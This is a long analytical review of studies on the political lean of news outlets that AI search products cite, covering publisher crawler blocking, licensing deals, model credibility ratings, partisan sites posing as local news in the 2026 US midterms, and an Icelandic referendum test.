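Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, followed 8,082 news and media websites from January 2022 to December 2025. They combined MBFC's ratings with monthly traffic estimates from SEMrush and archived copies of each site's robots.txt, the file that sets out which pages automated crawlers may fetch. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity have publicly committed to obeying these files.

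By the end of 2025, 3,224 sites (40%) had blocked at least one of five AI products, meaning they blocked either the crawler that builds the product's search index or the one that fetches pages for a user. Blocks on crawlers that only collect training text did not count. The most blocked product was Gemini (2,871 sites), followed by ChatGPT (2,613), Perplexity (2,331), Claude (484) and Grok (271). Gemini's total falls to 412 without Google-Extended, a setting that covers both training and the use of a site's content in Gemini's answers.

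The sites that block crawlers differ from the rest. The ranges below cover the five products.

| Type of site | Share of all sites | Share of blocking sites |
|---|---:|---:|
| Newspapers | 26% | 47–96% |
| Rated Least Biased or Left-Center | 52% | 75–92% |
| Rated High or Very High for factual reporting | 55% | 85–97% |

Right-leaning and far-left sites together make up the other 48% of the sample, but only 8–25% of the sites that block each product.

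Politics may not be why some outlets are cited more. Newspapers have archives to protect, and some have sued AI companies over them. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, sued Perplexity in October 2024. Zhou and colleagues do not compare left-leaning and right-leaning newspapers of the same size, so their figures can't separate the effect of an outlet's lean from the effect of its type.

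### How blocking changes the available outlets

Whatever an outlet's motive, blocking a product's crawler changes which outlets the product can use. If three equally popular outlets score -3, 0 and +3 for political lean, their average is zero. If the first blocks the crawler, the average rises to +1.5, although the other two haven't changed what they publish.

For every month, Zhou and colleagues averaged the MBFC scores of the sites that had not yet blocked a product, with fixed weights based on each site's search traffic in 2022. Because the weights were fixed, the average could move only when sites left or rejoined the pool. It moved right for ChatGPT and Perplexity, most clearly for ChatGPT, and stayed roughly flat for Gemini. The pools for Claude and Grok changed little because few sites had blocked them. The whole chart spans about 0.7 points on MBFC's 20-point scale, so even ChatGPT's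 shift is small.

To test whether blocking affects an outlet's traffic, the team used differences in when outlets blocked Perplexity. They compared the change in clicks from Perplexity at each blocking outlet with the change at outlets that had not blocked it. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as growth in Perplexity's users. The data include 2,309 outlets that blocked Perplexity and 5,427 that never did.

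Before the blocks, clicks to the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards, the blocking outlets lost about 46–48% of their clicks from Perplexity. That range comes from the average change in log(1 + clicks), which the three statistical methods estimated at −0.61 to −0.65 (1 − *e*⁻⁰·⁶⁵ ≈ 0.48). The percentage is approximate because adding 1 to include months with no clicks affects small outlets more than large ones.

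It is unclear why the outlets kept the other half of their clicks. An outlet counted as blocking even if it blocked only one of Perplexity's two crawlers, so Perplexity may still have had access to some of these sites.

Most of the clicks lost by outlets that blocked Perplexity seem to have gone to other large outlets. When the share of similar-sized outlets blocking Perplexity rose by 10 percentage points, an outlet that didn't block it gained about 52% more clicks. The gain was about 17% when the blocking outlets had a similar factual rating, and only 4% when they had a similar political lean. So if a large left-leaning newspaper blocks Perplexity, its clicks won't necessarily go to another left-leaning outlet. Perplexity's clicks drifted right over the period, towards the average for ordinary search.

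FDD, a Washington think tank, argues in *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026) that models often send users to state media because these are free to read, while prominent Western outlets use paywalls and block AI crawlers. Zhou and colleagues confirm that reliable outlets block crawlers more often. But in their data, the clicks that reliable outlets lost tended to go to other reliable outlets, at least on Perplexity.

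### Clicks are not citations

Zhou and colleagues also compared the five products with ordinary search. Their slant index averages the MBFC scores of the sites that users visited from each product in 2025, weighted by clicks. A negative number means a lean to the left.

| Where the clicks came from | Slant index | Sites that had blocked the product |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | -0.41 | 2,331 |
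| Gemini | -0.42 | 2,871 |
| Ordinary search | -0.43 | |
| Grok | -0.47 | 271 |
| ChatGPT | -0.48 | 2,613 |
| Claude | -0.72 | 484 |

Claude is the only product clearly to the left of ordinary search, and the gap of 0.29 is less than 2% of the scale. All six averages fall well within MBFC's "Least Biased" range.

Access explains little of this ranking. Claude still has access to most of the centrist and left-leaning outlets that block ChatGPT, which is consistent with its place in the ranking. But even fewer sites have blocked Grok, and Grok's index is almost the same as ChatGPT's.

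Although the average lean was similar, users of AI products visited fewer partisan sites on either side than users of ordinary search did. Between 53% and 66% of clicks from AI products went to sites that MBFC rates in the center, compared with 31% of clicks from search. One reason is that users of AI products visited fewer newspapers (6–13% of clicks, against 24% from search) and more academic journals, foundations and other organisations. Such organisations may account for some of Claude's leftward tilt, since it also favoured them in Minici and colleagues' audit.

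These figures are based on the links users clicked, not all the links a product showed. Suppose a product cites two outlets 1,000 times each, one scoring -3 and the other +3. If users click the first outlet's links 40 times and the second's 20 times, the slant index is (40 × -3 + 20 × 3) / 60, or -1.0, even though the citations are balanced. Claude's index could be further left because Claude cites different sites, its users are more liberal, or they ask about different things.

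This may be why the products rank in a different order than in Yang's Search Arena data, where OpenAI's models had a smaller left-leaning share than Google's or Perplexity's. The two studies also used different rating schemes.

The result on blocking is less affected by this problem because it comes from tracking the same outlets over time. Perplexity's users are unlikely to have lost interest in each newspaper in the same month that it blocked the crawler. The drop in clicks therefore probably reflects a drop in citations, though Perplexity may also have kept some links but shown less text with them, making people less likely to click.

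### Licensing deals

AI companies pay some publishers to use their articles. In August 2025 the Media Research Center, the conservative group that had criticised NewsGuard's ratings, complained to the US government that these deals favour the left. Its case appears in *MRC Warns Trump Admin* (2025) on NewsBusters, which the group publishes.

The group counted 97 agreements between media companies and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI. AllSides had rated the media company in 39 of them. According to the article's note on methods, 21 were left-leaning, 14 center and 2 right-leaning. These add up to 37, not 39, and don't match the 59% left-leaning share the group gave the government. A count of 23 left-leaning outlets would fix both problems. The article also gives 21 as the number of left-leaning outlets with OpenAI deals, so the note may have used OpenAI's figure instead of the total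 for all five companies.

Left-leaning outlets outnumber right-leaning ones by more than ten to one with either figure. But ratings cover only 40% of the companies, and the unrated ones include HarperCollins, a book publisher rather than a news outlet. If 23 agreements are with left-leaning outlets, they make up 24% of all 97.

NewsBusters lists OpenAI deals with two right-leaning outlets, Fox News and the New York Post, but the Fox News entry is also doubtful. NewsBusters says elsewhere that News Corp is the only right-leaning group with such a deal. News Corp owns the Post, while Fox News belongs to a separate company, Fox Corporation.

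David Bozell, the group's president, asked the Office of Management and Budget whether the deals violate President Trump's executive order on ideological neutrality in AI, and asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate them as unfair and anticompetitive. Bozell argued that courts allow AI companies to train on publicly available material, so the deals are unnecessary and may exist to send money to favoured outlets. But publishers have sued AI companies, so the companies may simply be paying for licences to avoid lawsuits. Evidence of favouritism would be stronger if conservative publishers of similar size had sought deals and failed to get them, but the article gives no such case.

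The count is more than a year old. No one seems to have published a current list of deals that includes the outlets' ratings, so it is unclear whether the ratio still holds.

A more basic gap is that the complaint concerns training data. An article in the training data can influence what a model writes, but the product still has to retrieve a page to link to it. Licences could raise an outlet's citations if they make its pages easier to retrieve or require the company to show links.

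Some circumstantial evidence supports this. In Yang's data, the Associated Press and the Financial Times were among the five news outlets that OpenAI's models cited most, and NewsBusters says both have deals with OpenAI. But both are large, reputable outlets, so OpenAI's models might have cited them often even without a licence. An AP licence also wouldn't necessarily move the measured lean to the left. In his letter, Bozell uses the agency as an example of a left-leaning outlet, but DomainDemo places it in the center.

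To test whether licensing deals affect citations, researchers could use the method that Zhou and colleagues used to test blocking. They would count an outlet's citations before and after it signed a deal, then compare the change with the change at similar outlets that had not signed. They would also need to know what each contract covers, because a publisher can block a company's crawler and still supply the same articles under licence.

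According to Fox News, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, said in 2024 that the magazine wanted to shape the AI industry through its agreement with OpenAI. He compared the situation to the early years of Facebook, when publishers might have pressed for its News Feed to treat established brands differently from unknown ones.

The AI companies do not appear to have answered the licensing complaint publicly. When Fox News asked about the group's wider claim that chatbots rely on left-wing media, Google said it designs Gemini to give neutral responses, but did not address which outlets Gemini cites. OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply.

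### How models rate news outlets

A language model learns about news outlets from its training text, so it can rate an outlet without opening a page. Yang and Menczer (2025), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta the domain names of 7,523 news sites and asked them to score each site's credibility from 0 to 1. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models largely agreed with one another (average rank correlation of 0.79). They agreed less with the combined human ratings from Lin and colleagues (0.50).

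Yang and Menczer tested for political slant by subtracting the human rating from each model's rating for 2,683 sites with a known audience lean. Relative to the human ratings, seven of the nine models (all but GPT-4 and o1-mini) scored left-leaning sites significantly higher than right-leaning ones. Telling a model to answer as a Republican reversed the slant in all nine.

Subtracting the human rating may not fully remove real differences in quality. A model that spreads its scores more widely than people do might give 0.95 to a site people rate 0.8, and 0.35 to one they rate 0.4. The first site then seems overrated and the second underrated, even if the model ignores politics. Left-leaning sites in the data had higher human ratings on average, so this effect could look like a left-leaning slant. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because five models showed no significant slant when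 told to answer as an independent, and they would presumably have spread their scores in that role too.

The slant may also come from expert judgements in the training text. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three models' ratings of 27 US outlets with MBFC's factual ratings and with a survey of how much Americans trust each outlet.

| Credibility ratings compared | Rank correlation |
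|---|---:|
| Models and MBFC | 0.80 to 0.84 |
| Models and Democrats | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Models and Republicans | -0.24 to -0.01 |
| MBFC and Democrats | 0.72 |
| MBFC and Republicans | -0.47 |

A model that copied MBFC exactly would seem biased towards Democrats, because MBFC's ratings are much closer to Democrats' ratings than to Republicans'. In explaining ratings, two of the three models sometimes mentioned MBFC or AllSides, so their training data probably included such ratings. Whether this makes the models biased depends on whether the expert raters are biased, as conservatives argue. The correlations are also rough, because they cover only 27 outlets, all well known.

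In *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, Peterson (2024) told six models from 2024 that the user intended to support or oppose a news outlet, for example by promoting it on social media or by refusing to speak to an uncle who disliked it. Another model scored each reply as praise (+1), neutral (0) or criticism (-1). Peterson then estimated how much the scores depended on the outlet's lean and reliability, using Ad Fontes ratings for both.

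Before Peterson controlled for reliability, the models appeared less favourable to right-leaning outlets. With reliability held constant, lean had no significant effect in the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, but a small effect against right-leaning outlets remained in Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 and Qwen 1.5. Reliability mattered more than lean in most of the models, though the two effects were nearly equal in Llama and Qwen. When Peterson used lean scores from AllSides instead of Ad Fontes, the effect in Gemini disappeared and lean became more important than reliability in Llama.

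The analysis assumes the reliability ratings are correct. If Ad Fontes marked conservative outlets down unfairly and the models did the same, holding reliability constant would hide the bias. Peterson's result is therefore consistent with a model that avoids unreliable outlets, but it doesn't rule out one that has learned the raters' political leanings.

### Whether these judgements affect citations

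A model that rates the New York Times above Fox News won't necessarily cite it more often. Yang and Menczer note that leaked instructions for several products appear to tell the model to consider a source's credibility, but that it is unclear how the models apply this. Testing whether a model's ratings affect its citations requires giving it articles from left- and right-leaning outlets and seeing which ones it cites.

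Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, did so with 1,340 questions about news events from 2024. For each question, five models received one article from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet, with the outlets' names, and wrote an answer with citations. The team ran every question with the articles in both orders and calculated:

Citation preference = (left citations − right citations) / (left citations + right citations) × 100%

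All five models favoured the left-leaning articles, by between 5% and 11%. GPT-4o's score was about 9%, or roughly 55 left-leaning citations for every 45 right-leaning ones. The team repeated the test without the outlets' names, and again with the names swapped between the two articles. They conclude that the preference comes mainly from the names rather than the content. An instruction to avoid bias made the preference stronger.

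*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) links this behaviour to how the models rate outlets. The researchers first had 12 models compare matching stories under different outlets' names and choose the one with higher journalistic standards. For each of 3,855 events, the models then chose among three real articles, one each from the left, centre and right. Swapping the outlets' names changed the choices in the direction the first test predicted. Smaller models had weaker preferences and chose more evenly.

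Khan and colleagues also found some preference against right-leaning articles when they hid the outlets' names, so the content affected the models' choices in their test too. Their models had to pick a single article, which is a different task from citing several in an answer.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. It tested three GPT-6 models and three current Claude models on five questions about the 2026 midterms. For each question, every model received the same ten search results in random order: three articles each from left-leaning, center and right-leaning outlets, and one containing a false or conspiratorial claim. To measure political lean, Hagar looked at the first three citations, subtracted the number of left-leaning articles from the number of right-leaning ones, and divided by the number of citations counted.

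All six models leaned left, from -0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to -0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A score of -0.36 means about one more left-leaning than right-leaning article among the first three citations. The search results were balanced, so the retriever can't have caused the lean. But Hagar did not hide or swap the outlets' names in this test, and the left-leaning articles may have answered the five questions better.

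These preferences are too weak to fully explain the shortage of right-leaning outlets in Yang's data, where each provider cited at least 20 left-leaning links for every right-leaning one. GPT-4o's left-to-right ratio in Dai and colleagues' test was about 1.2 to one. If a third of GPT-6.1 Sol's first three citations went to center outlets, its ratio in Hagar's test would be a little over three to one. The studies use different ratings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the imbalance is already in the search results.

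A page's position in the search results can also affect whether it is cited, regardless of any preference the model has for the outlet. In an example from *CITECHOICE* (2026), a US Customs and Border Protection page was cited when it ranked first but not when it ranked fifth, even though the competing page came from the same site. A retriever that ranks left-leaning outlets higher could therefore make a model seem to prefer them.

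Attempts to change the models' choices have had mixed results. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), an Icelandic test, found that listing trusted sites in the instructions had only a weak effect on citations and barely changed the political profile of the cited outlets. When Hagar added a note that the user liked a particular publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often. In Hagar's test the publisher was always in the search results, which a live search can't guarantee.

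Models may also rely more on an outlet's name when they have little other information. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied how models choose products, hotels and research papers, and found that supplying missing information about an item weakened their preference for certain sources. The articles in Dai and colleagues' study averaged only about 89 words, so a product that reads whole pages might be less influenced by the outlet's name.

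No published study seems to have measured how a live product rates outlets alongside the pages it retrieved and the ones it cited. Amani and colleagues' donated conversations already provide part of this data, the search results and the citations. Scoring those outlets for political lean would show whether ChatGPT, Claude and Grok skip right-leaning pages that their searches return, or seldom receive any.

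## Partisan sites in answers about the 2026 US elections

Raters can only score outlets they know about. Before the midterm elections of November 2026, political groups set up websites that look like local newspapers and promote particular candidates, some of them only weeks before the vote. In two tests that autumn, chatbots often cited such sites. Both tests focused on subjects the sites had covered, so they don't show how often an ordinary voter would come across such sites.

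### Sites that pose as local newspapers

Journalists call these sites "pink slime", after a cheap filler in ground beef. A typical one has the name and layout of a town newspaper, runs articles without bylines, and either hides its owner or mentions it only in small print. The articles may be accurate, but the sites mislead readers about who wrote them and why.

The Alaska Navigator describes itself as independent news. According to Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites*, it belongs to One Nation, a non-profit that works with the Senate Republicans' main campaign fund and does not have to name its donors. The site discloses its ownership only in faint type at the bottom of the page. One article credits Dan Sullivan, a Republican senator in a close race, with leading efforts against fentanyl trafficking, but the only evidence it gives is his vote for a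 bill that 84 senators supported. The site's domain dates from 20 March 2026, but the site carries an article dated January, which someone added with a tool for generating dummy content.

Popular Information found five more One Nation sites, in Maine, Ohio, Iowa, Georgia and New Hampshire. The Georgia site, the Peach State Post, copied a full story from an Atlanta news site. Copied local news makes a site look more like a newspaper. It also makes the site harder to classify, because a reviewer who opens a few pages may find nothing partisan.

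Groups on the left do the same. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that American Independent Media runs the Alaska Independent, another site covering Alaska's Senate race, and that the site's domain dates from 30 May. The Columbia Journalism Review (CJR, 2024) reported that people associate the practice more with conservative groups, such as the Metric Media network, but that it had spread across the political spectrum, and gave the example of a site that promoted Democrats in lesser-known races. Some sites also rely on a real newspaper's reputation. The California Courier uses the name of an established paper and does not disclose its apparent Republican ties, according to The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* (2026).

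In 2024 NewsGuard counted 1,265 politically motivated sites posing as local news, compared with 1,213 websites of real local newspapers, according to Energy Daily. The total includes 167 Russian disinformation sites, and a site with a dozen articles counts the same as one with thousands.

### Why thinly covered races leave room for them

A close Senate race gets hundreds of articles from established outlets, but a House race in a district with a shrinking local paper may get few, and a city council race almost none. Zhou and colleagues found that many newspapers also block AI crawlers, which leaves AI search products even fewer articles to use.

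Suppose a product can choose from 200 articles about a Senate race and ten about a council race, and a partisan site wrote five of the articles on each. If the product picked five articles at random for each answer, it would include at least one from the partisan site in about 12% of answers on the Senate race and more than 99% of answers on the council race.

Specific questions make AI search products more likely to cite partisan sites. A state election office or an online encyclopaedia can usually show who is running. But answering which candidate has a plan to lower drug prices requires a page about that candidate and that issue, which perhaps only the campaign and a friendly website have published. AI search products split one question into several narrower searches, so they may look for such pages even when the user's question was broad.

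Foreign propagandists exploit AI search in a similar way. Lawfare describes state-backed outlets that imitate legitimate media and tailor their material to search engines, often so that AI models will repeat it.

### NewsGuard's audit of seven chatbots

Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes at length from an audit of seven chatbots that two NewsGuard analysts published in Politico in September 2026. NewsGuard picked six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that pose as local news, and wrote questions based on their recent coverage of candidates and issues. Of the chatbots' 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site posing as local news.

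| Chatbot | Share of answers citing a partisan site | Answers out of 24 |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 17 |
| Copilot | 54.2% | 13 |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 13 |
| Claude | 50.0% | 12 |
| Gemini | 41.7% | 10 |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | 9 |
| Grok | 29.2% | 7 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. The ten-answer gap between ChatGPT and Grok probably reflects a real difference, but only three answers separate Copilot and Perplexity from Gemini, so the order in the middle of the table means little.

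NewsGuard based each question on a partisan site's coverage, so there was nearly always a relevant partisan page to find. The 48.2% figure therefore estimates how often chatbots cite such a site when one has written about the subject. It would be much lower for a random sample of election questions if, as seems likely, these sites have written about only a small part of what voters ask.

The figure also measures citations rather than false claims. Slashdot's headline is a question about misinformation, but an answer can cite a partisan site for something true, such as a candidate's vote on a bill.

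Chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers (61) and right-leaning sites in 11.9% (20). These counts add up to the 81 answers that cited any partisan site, so no answer seems to have cited both sides. If half the questions came from each side's coverage, and chatbots cited partisan sites only from that side, they cited a left-leaning site for about 73% of the questions from left-leaning coverage and a right-leaning site for about 24% of those from right-leaning coverage.

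NewsGuard's analysts suggest that this gap may be due more to how often the sites publish than to political bias in the chatbots, since the progressive sites posted far more often. That is plausible, because a retriever is more likely to find a site that has several articles on a subject. But with only six sites on each side, one or two very active ones could account for much of the difference. A better test would compare left-leaning and right-leaning sites with similar numbers of articles on similar races.

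Only one of the 168 answers mentioned that a site it cited was partisan. In 13 answers (7.7%), the text cited only partisan sites, although a list at the end included other links. A reader who didn't check that list would have seen what looked like a local newspaper, with no other source to compare it with.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this result. As Novaknown points out, it sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that shows its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and evidence that chatbots cite partisan sites without a warning makes such labels more attractive. Politico published the audit but did not replicate it. There is little room for bias in the count, since anyone can check whether an answer links to a particular site, but more in the choice of sites and questions. A bias towards the left, which conservatives often accuse NewsGuard of, would not explain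 why it reported more citations of left-leaning sites.

In another test before the midterms, Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found that 90% of their answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). This figure is less useful for judging sources because it combines all three faults. An answer with excellent sources and one wrong date could count as a failure.

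### NPR's test of ChatGPT

NPR, the US public radio organization, tested one network of sites in more detail by putting 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on 22 and 23 October. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers (51%), according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). Of those 19 answers, 17 cited a site posing as a local news outlet and two cited one of the network's state-level sites.

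VisionHeight, a digital security firm, had identified the network, which has 37 sites. Ten of them pose as local news outlets, and each promotes one Democrat in a competitive House race. A second site for each of the ten candidates carries opinion articles urging people to vote for them. The network also promotes other candidates, mostly Democrats, and carries some nonpartisan posts.

One of the ten, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about Sean McCann, the Democratic candidate in Michigan's 4th district. NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in the district cared about affordability. ChatGPT's answer listed McCann first, described his published plan as the most detailed, and linked to the Beacon. The site may also have affected the ranking. If one candidate has a website full of articles about his policies and his opponent doesn't, a model that compares what it finds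 online may rate the first candidate's policies as more thought out.

The sites seem designed for AI search. They explicitly allow a long list of AI crawlers, and many of their articles consist of questions and answers, which probably helps them match what people type into a chatbot. Each site also has a file called llms.txt that lists its articles in plain text for language models, something most websites lack.

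The operator remains unknown. All 37 sites date from 15 September, seven weeks before the election, and all but one were registered within eight minutes of each other, which suggests a single operator. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee denied involvement, as did JoAnna Mendoza, one of the candidates the sites promoted. McCann and three Democratic fundraising groups did not respond to NPR.

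In its most local questions, NPR asked about five Michigan city council candidates whom the network's Wolverine State Report had covered, and ChatGPT cited that site every time. This fits the idea that partisan sites are more likely to be cited when a race gets little coverage, but five questions are too few to establish a pattern, and NPR didn't compare them with similar questions about well-covered races.

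Gemini cited none of the network's sites, although it declined to answer seven of the questions. The sites were also missing from Google's first page of results and its AI Overviews. They may have been missing because Google acted against this network. In early October, one of the sites had appeared on Google's first page, above the election reference site Ballotpedia. Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action". Gemini doesn't exclude partisan sites in general, since it cited them in ten of its answers to NewsGuard.

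OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can make their own judgements, and that the company acts on problems when it learns of them. It is unclear what OpenAI changed. After this response, NPR ran one query five more times, and ChatGPT cited the Beacon in all five answers. Some no longer said McCann had the most detailed plan, but that could be chance, because a chatbot's answers vary and NPR had originally asked each question only once.

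OpenAI's defence would be stronger if the answers identified who ran the sites. A reader can't judge a source properly when its name and appearance hide its purpose. The AI companies do not appear to have responded publicly to NewsGuard's audit.

Renée DiResta of Georgetown University, who studies online influence campaigns, told NPR that it makes sense for campaigns to write for chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive. Patrick Warren of Clemson University, whom NPR also interviewed, noted that disguised advertising has a long history. Most of the network's sites are openly partisan and link to evidence such as congressional voting records, so their pages may be no less accurate than a campaign's own. If ChatGPT had linked to McCann's campaign website for his affordability plan, the facts might have been the same, but readers would have known their source.

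### What the models cited on 35 Senate races

GPT cites campaign websites quite often. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, asked five AI models the same question about each of that year's 35 Senate races, every day for 18 days up to and including election day. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model for each race each day. Unlike NewsGuard, they did not base their question on what partisan sites had covered, so their results probably give a better picture of ordinary answers.

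The question was simple and open-ended, so each model had to decide whether the voter needed to know how to vote, where the candidates stood or who was ahead. Miyazaki and Thompson recorded each model's searches, the pages it received and the few it cited.

The models already differed in what they searched for. Claude looked up polls for 30% of its answers and the candidates' positions for 6%. GPT and Gemini searched mainly for positions and hardly ever for polls, while Grok looked up information on the candidates, the issues and how to vote.

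These choices can affect which outlets a model cites. A search for polls is likely to find news reports and polling sites. A search for a candidate's position on taxes will more often find the candidate's own website, or a site like the Alaska Navigator that exists to publicise that position. Claude often searched for polls, which may have made it less likely to find partisan sites in this study. When NewsGuard asked about issues that the partisan sites had covered, Claude cited one of those sites in half of its answers.

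The models also cited different kinds of sites. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own sites. Over half of Claude's were to news. Claude also cited Wikipedia and polls, but almost never a government or campaign site. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events such as elections, more often than any site that compiles polls.

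Most pairs of models shared less than 10% of their sources when asked the same question on the same day. A model may cite different pages when asked again, which could account for some of the difference. It probably doesn't account for most of it, unless newer models vary far more than GPT-4o mini, which gave mostly the same links when Minici and colleagues repeated a request.

The news outlet each model relied on most also differed:

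| Model | Most-cited news outlet |
|---|---|
| GPT | Associated Press |
| Claude | Yahoo |
| Gemini | PBS |
| Grok | New York Times |

The Associated Press was also among the outlets that OpenAI's models cited most in Yang's data from spring 2025, so this preference seems to have lasted through several generations of models. Grok's preference for the New York Times surprised Miyazaki and Thompson. Part of the reason may be that far fewer news sites had blocked Grok than ChatGPT or Gemini by the end of 2025.

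These findings don't measure political lean. Miyazaki and Thompson's categories describe types of source, and a model's top outlet may supply only a small part of its news. Claude's top outlet, Yahoo, is especially hard to interpret because it republishes articles from many other outlets. A lean score for Yahoo would apply equally to a report from a conservative newspaper and one from a liberal magazine.

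A lean score would also cover much less of GPT's answers than of Claude's. Government and campaign sites together received over 40% of GPT's citations, and studies of outlet lean usually leave both out because they aren't news. Campaign sites are as one-sided as any partisan newspaper. An answer may still be balanced if GPT cites both candidates' sites, but if it cites only one, the answer could favour that candidate even when every news outlet it cites is in the center.

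Senate races are among the best-covered contests in a midterm year, so these results probably understate how much models depend on partisan sites in smaller races. The results could still show how often a neutral question leads to a partisan site. Researchers could search the 15,750 answers for links to the six sites that One Nation set up in states with important Senate races.

### How an unrated site drops out of a lean score

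A study of outlet lean would probably miss nearly all the sites NPR tested. DomainDemo uses links people shared up to April 2022, more than four years before the network existed. Editorial raters could assess a new site, but someone has to notice it first, and seven weeks is little time for that. The Kalamazoo Beacon's 16 stories would barely meet Ad Fontes' minimum of 15 articles for a full rating.

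In a hypothetical example, a product's answers about a House race contain 80 links to sites that look like news outlets. Of these, 20 go to a news agency with a lean score of zero, 10 to a left-leaning newspaper at -0.5, 10 to a right-leaning newspaper at +0.5, and 40 to a new site that promotes the Democratic candidate. The product's measured lean depends on how the researcher treats the new site.

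| Treatment of the new site | Mean lean | Left-leaning share | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missing from the list of news outlets | 0.00 | 25% | 100% |
| On the list, but with no lean score | 0.00 | 25% | 50% |
| On the list, with a score of -0.8 | -0.40 | 63% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the researcher would report perfect balance, even though half the links go to a site that supports one candidate. The 50% coverage in the second row at least shows that some links are unrated. Coverage in the first row doesn't show even that, because a site that isn't on the researcher's list of news outlets counts as neither rated nor unrated. High coverage, such as the 98.6% of news citations in Yang's data, therefore can't rule out this problem in an election season.

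Reliability scores are also missing for some sites. A study could find that nearly all rated citations go to reliable outlets because the least reliable sites have no rating.

More of the missing sites may be left-leaning than right-leaning. In NewsGuard's audit, chatbots cited left-leaning partisan sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, and the network NPR examined mostly promotes Democrats. Metric Media's conservative network is older, and CJR traced $14 million that non-profits and political committees spent on it in 2021 and 2022, so rating schemes may now include more of its sites. If so, lean scores for answers about the 2026 elections would leave out more material from the left than from the right. But NewsGuard and NPR chose their questions with partisan sites in mind, so their results are not a sound basis for estimating how much an overall lean score would change.

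An audit could reduce the problem by having people check who runs the unrated domains that a product cites most. Registration records would help them find sites that need further checking, such as one that claims to be an established newspaper but was registered in September. Popular Information identified One Nation's sites through disclosures in the sites' ads on Meta's platforms. Neither method would work automatically. A real local newsroom that opened this year would also have a new domain and no rating, and it might be the best source on a council race, so someone would have to read the site before deciding how to count it.

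## Lean outside the United States

Most lean scores in research on AI search come from American raters or voters. In other countries, many parties often compete in elections, a public broadcaster may have the largest news audience, and a small population may support only about a dozen national news outlets. These differences can change which outlets an AI search product cites and what a lean score means.

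### Scores from a national audience survey

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* reports a test of an AI system for Evrópuvefur, a public information service about the EU run by the University of Iceland. Researchers ran the test before a referendum planned for 29 August 2026 on whether Iceland should resume talks to join the EU. The system used Google's Gemini models to search the web and answer 287 questions. Gemini had also written the questions, based on speeches, news reports and fact-checks from the referendum debate.

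The researchers scored the cited outlets with a 2024 survey by Iceland's Media Commission, which asked a representative sample of Icelanders about their media use and political views. Each outlet's score comes from its own audience:

Audience skew = share of users on the right − share of users on the left

If 50% of an outlet's users were on the right and 20% on the left, the outlet would score +0.30. Iceland's population as a whole scores 0.00, so a positive score means an outlet's audience is further right than the country. Unlike DomainDemo, the method works without two dominant parties because it uses people's political views instead of their party.

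The survey also gave each audience a score from nationalist (negative) to internationalist (positive), on which the population scores +0.22.

| Outlet | Left–right | Nationalist–internationalist | References |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heimildin | -0.41 | +0.60 | 29 |
| Samstöðin | -0.36 | +0.52 | 4 |
| RÚV | -0.11 | +0.37 | 0 |
| Vísir | -0.02 | +0.27 | 33 |
| DV | +0.10 | +0.25 | 12 |
| mbl.is | +0.13 | +0.16 | 12 |
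| Mannlíf | +0.22 | +0.24 | 0 |
| Nútíminn | +0.50 | +0.14 | 11 |
| Fréttin.is | +0.55 | -0.08 | 11 |
| Útvarp Saga | +0.64 | -0.20 | 30 |
| Viðskiptablaðið | +0.64 | +0.38 | 11 |

The system's answers cited these outlets 153 times, and the citations had a weighted mean of +0.17 on the left–right scale. They therefore leaned right of the population, both overall and for every type of question. The system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source.

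The researchers call this analysis exploratory. The scores describe audiences rather than articles, the survey was two years old, and it included few users of some smaller outlets. The scores also cover only 153 references, roughly 9% of the estimated total. The answers that experts reviewed averaged 5.8 sources each, so all 287 answers probably contained about 1,670.

Vísir shows that an outlet's articles can differ from what its score suggests. Its audience is almost exactly in the political middle, but the expert reviewers marked some of the cited Vísir pages as untrustworthy. All of those pages were opinion pieces contributed by members of the public.

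### When one outlet sets the lean

Útvarp Saga, a broadcaster that openly opposes EU membership, received 30 of the 153 references. The mean of the other 123 is +0.06, so about two-thirds of the measured lean comes from this one outlet.

If each citation were an independent draw, the margin of error on the +0.17 would be about ±0.06, and chance would be unlikely to explain the lean. But the researchers also ran the same questions through Gemini 3 Pro with the same search tool and nearly the same instructions, this time requiring citations as a structured list instead of at the end of the answer. The mean in that run was -0.01, with only 10 citations to Útvarp Saga and 50 to RÚV.

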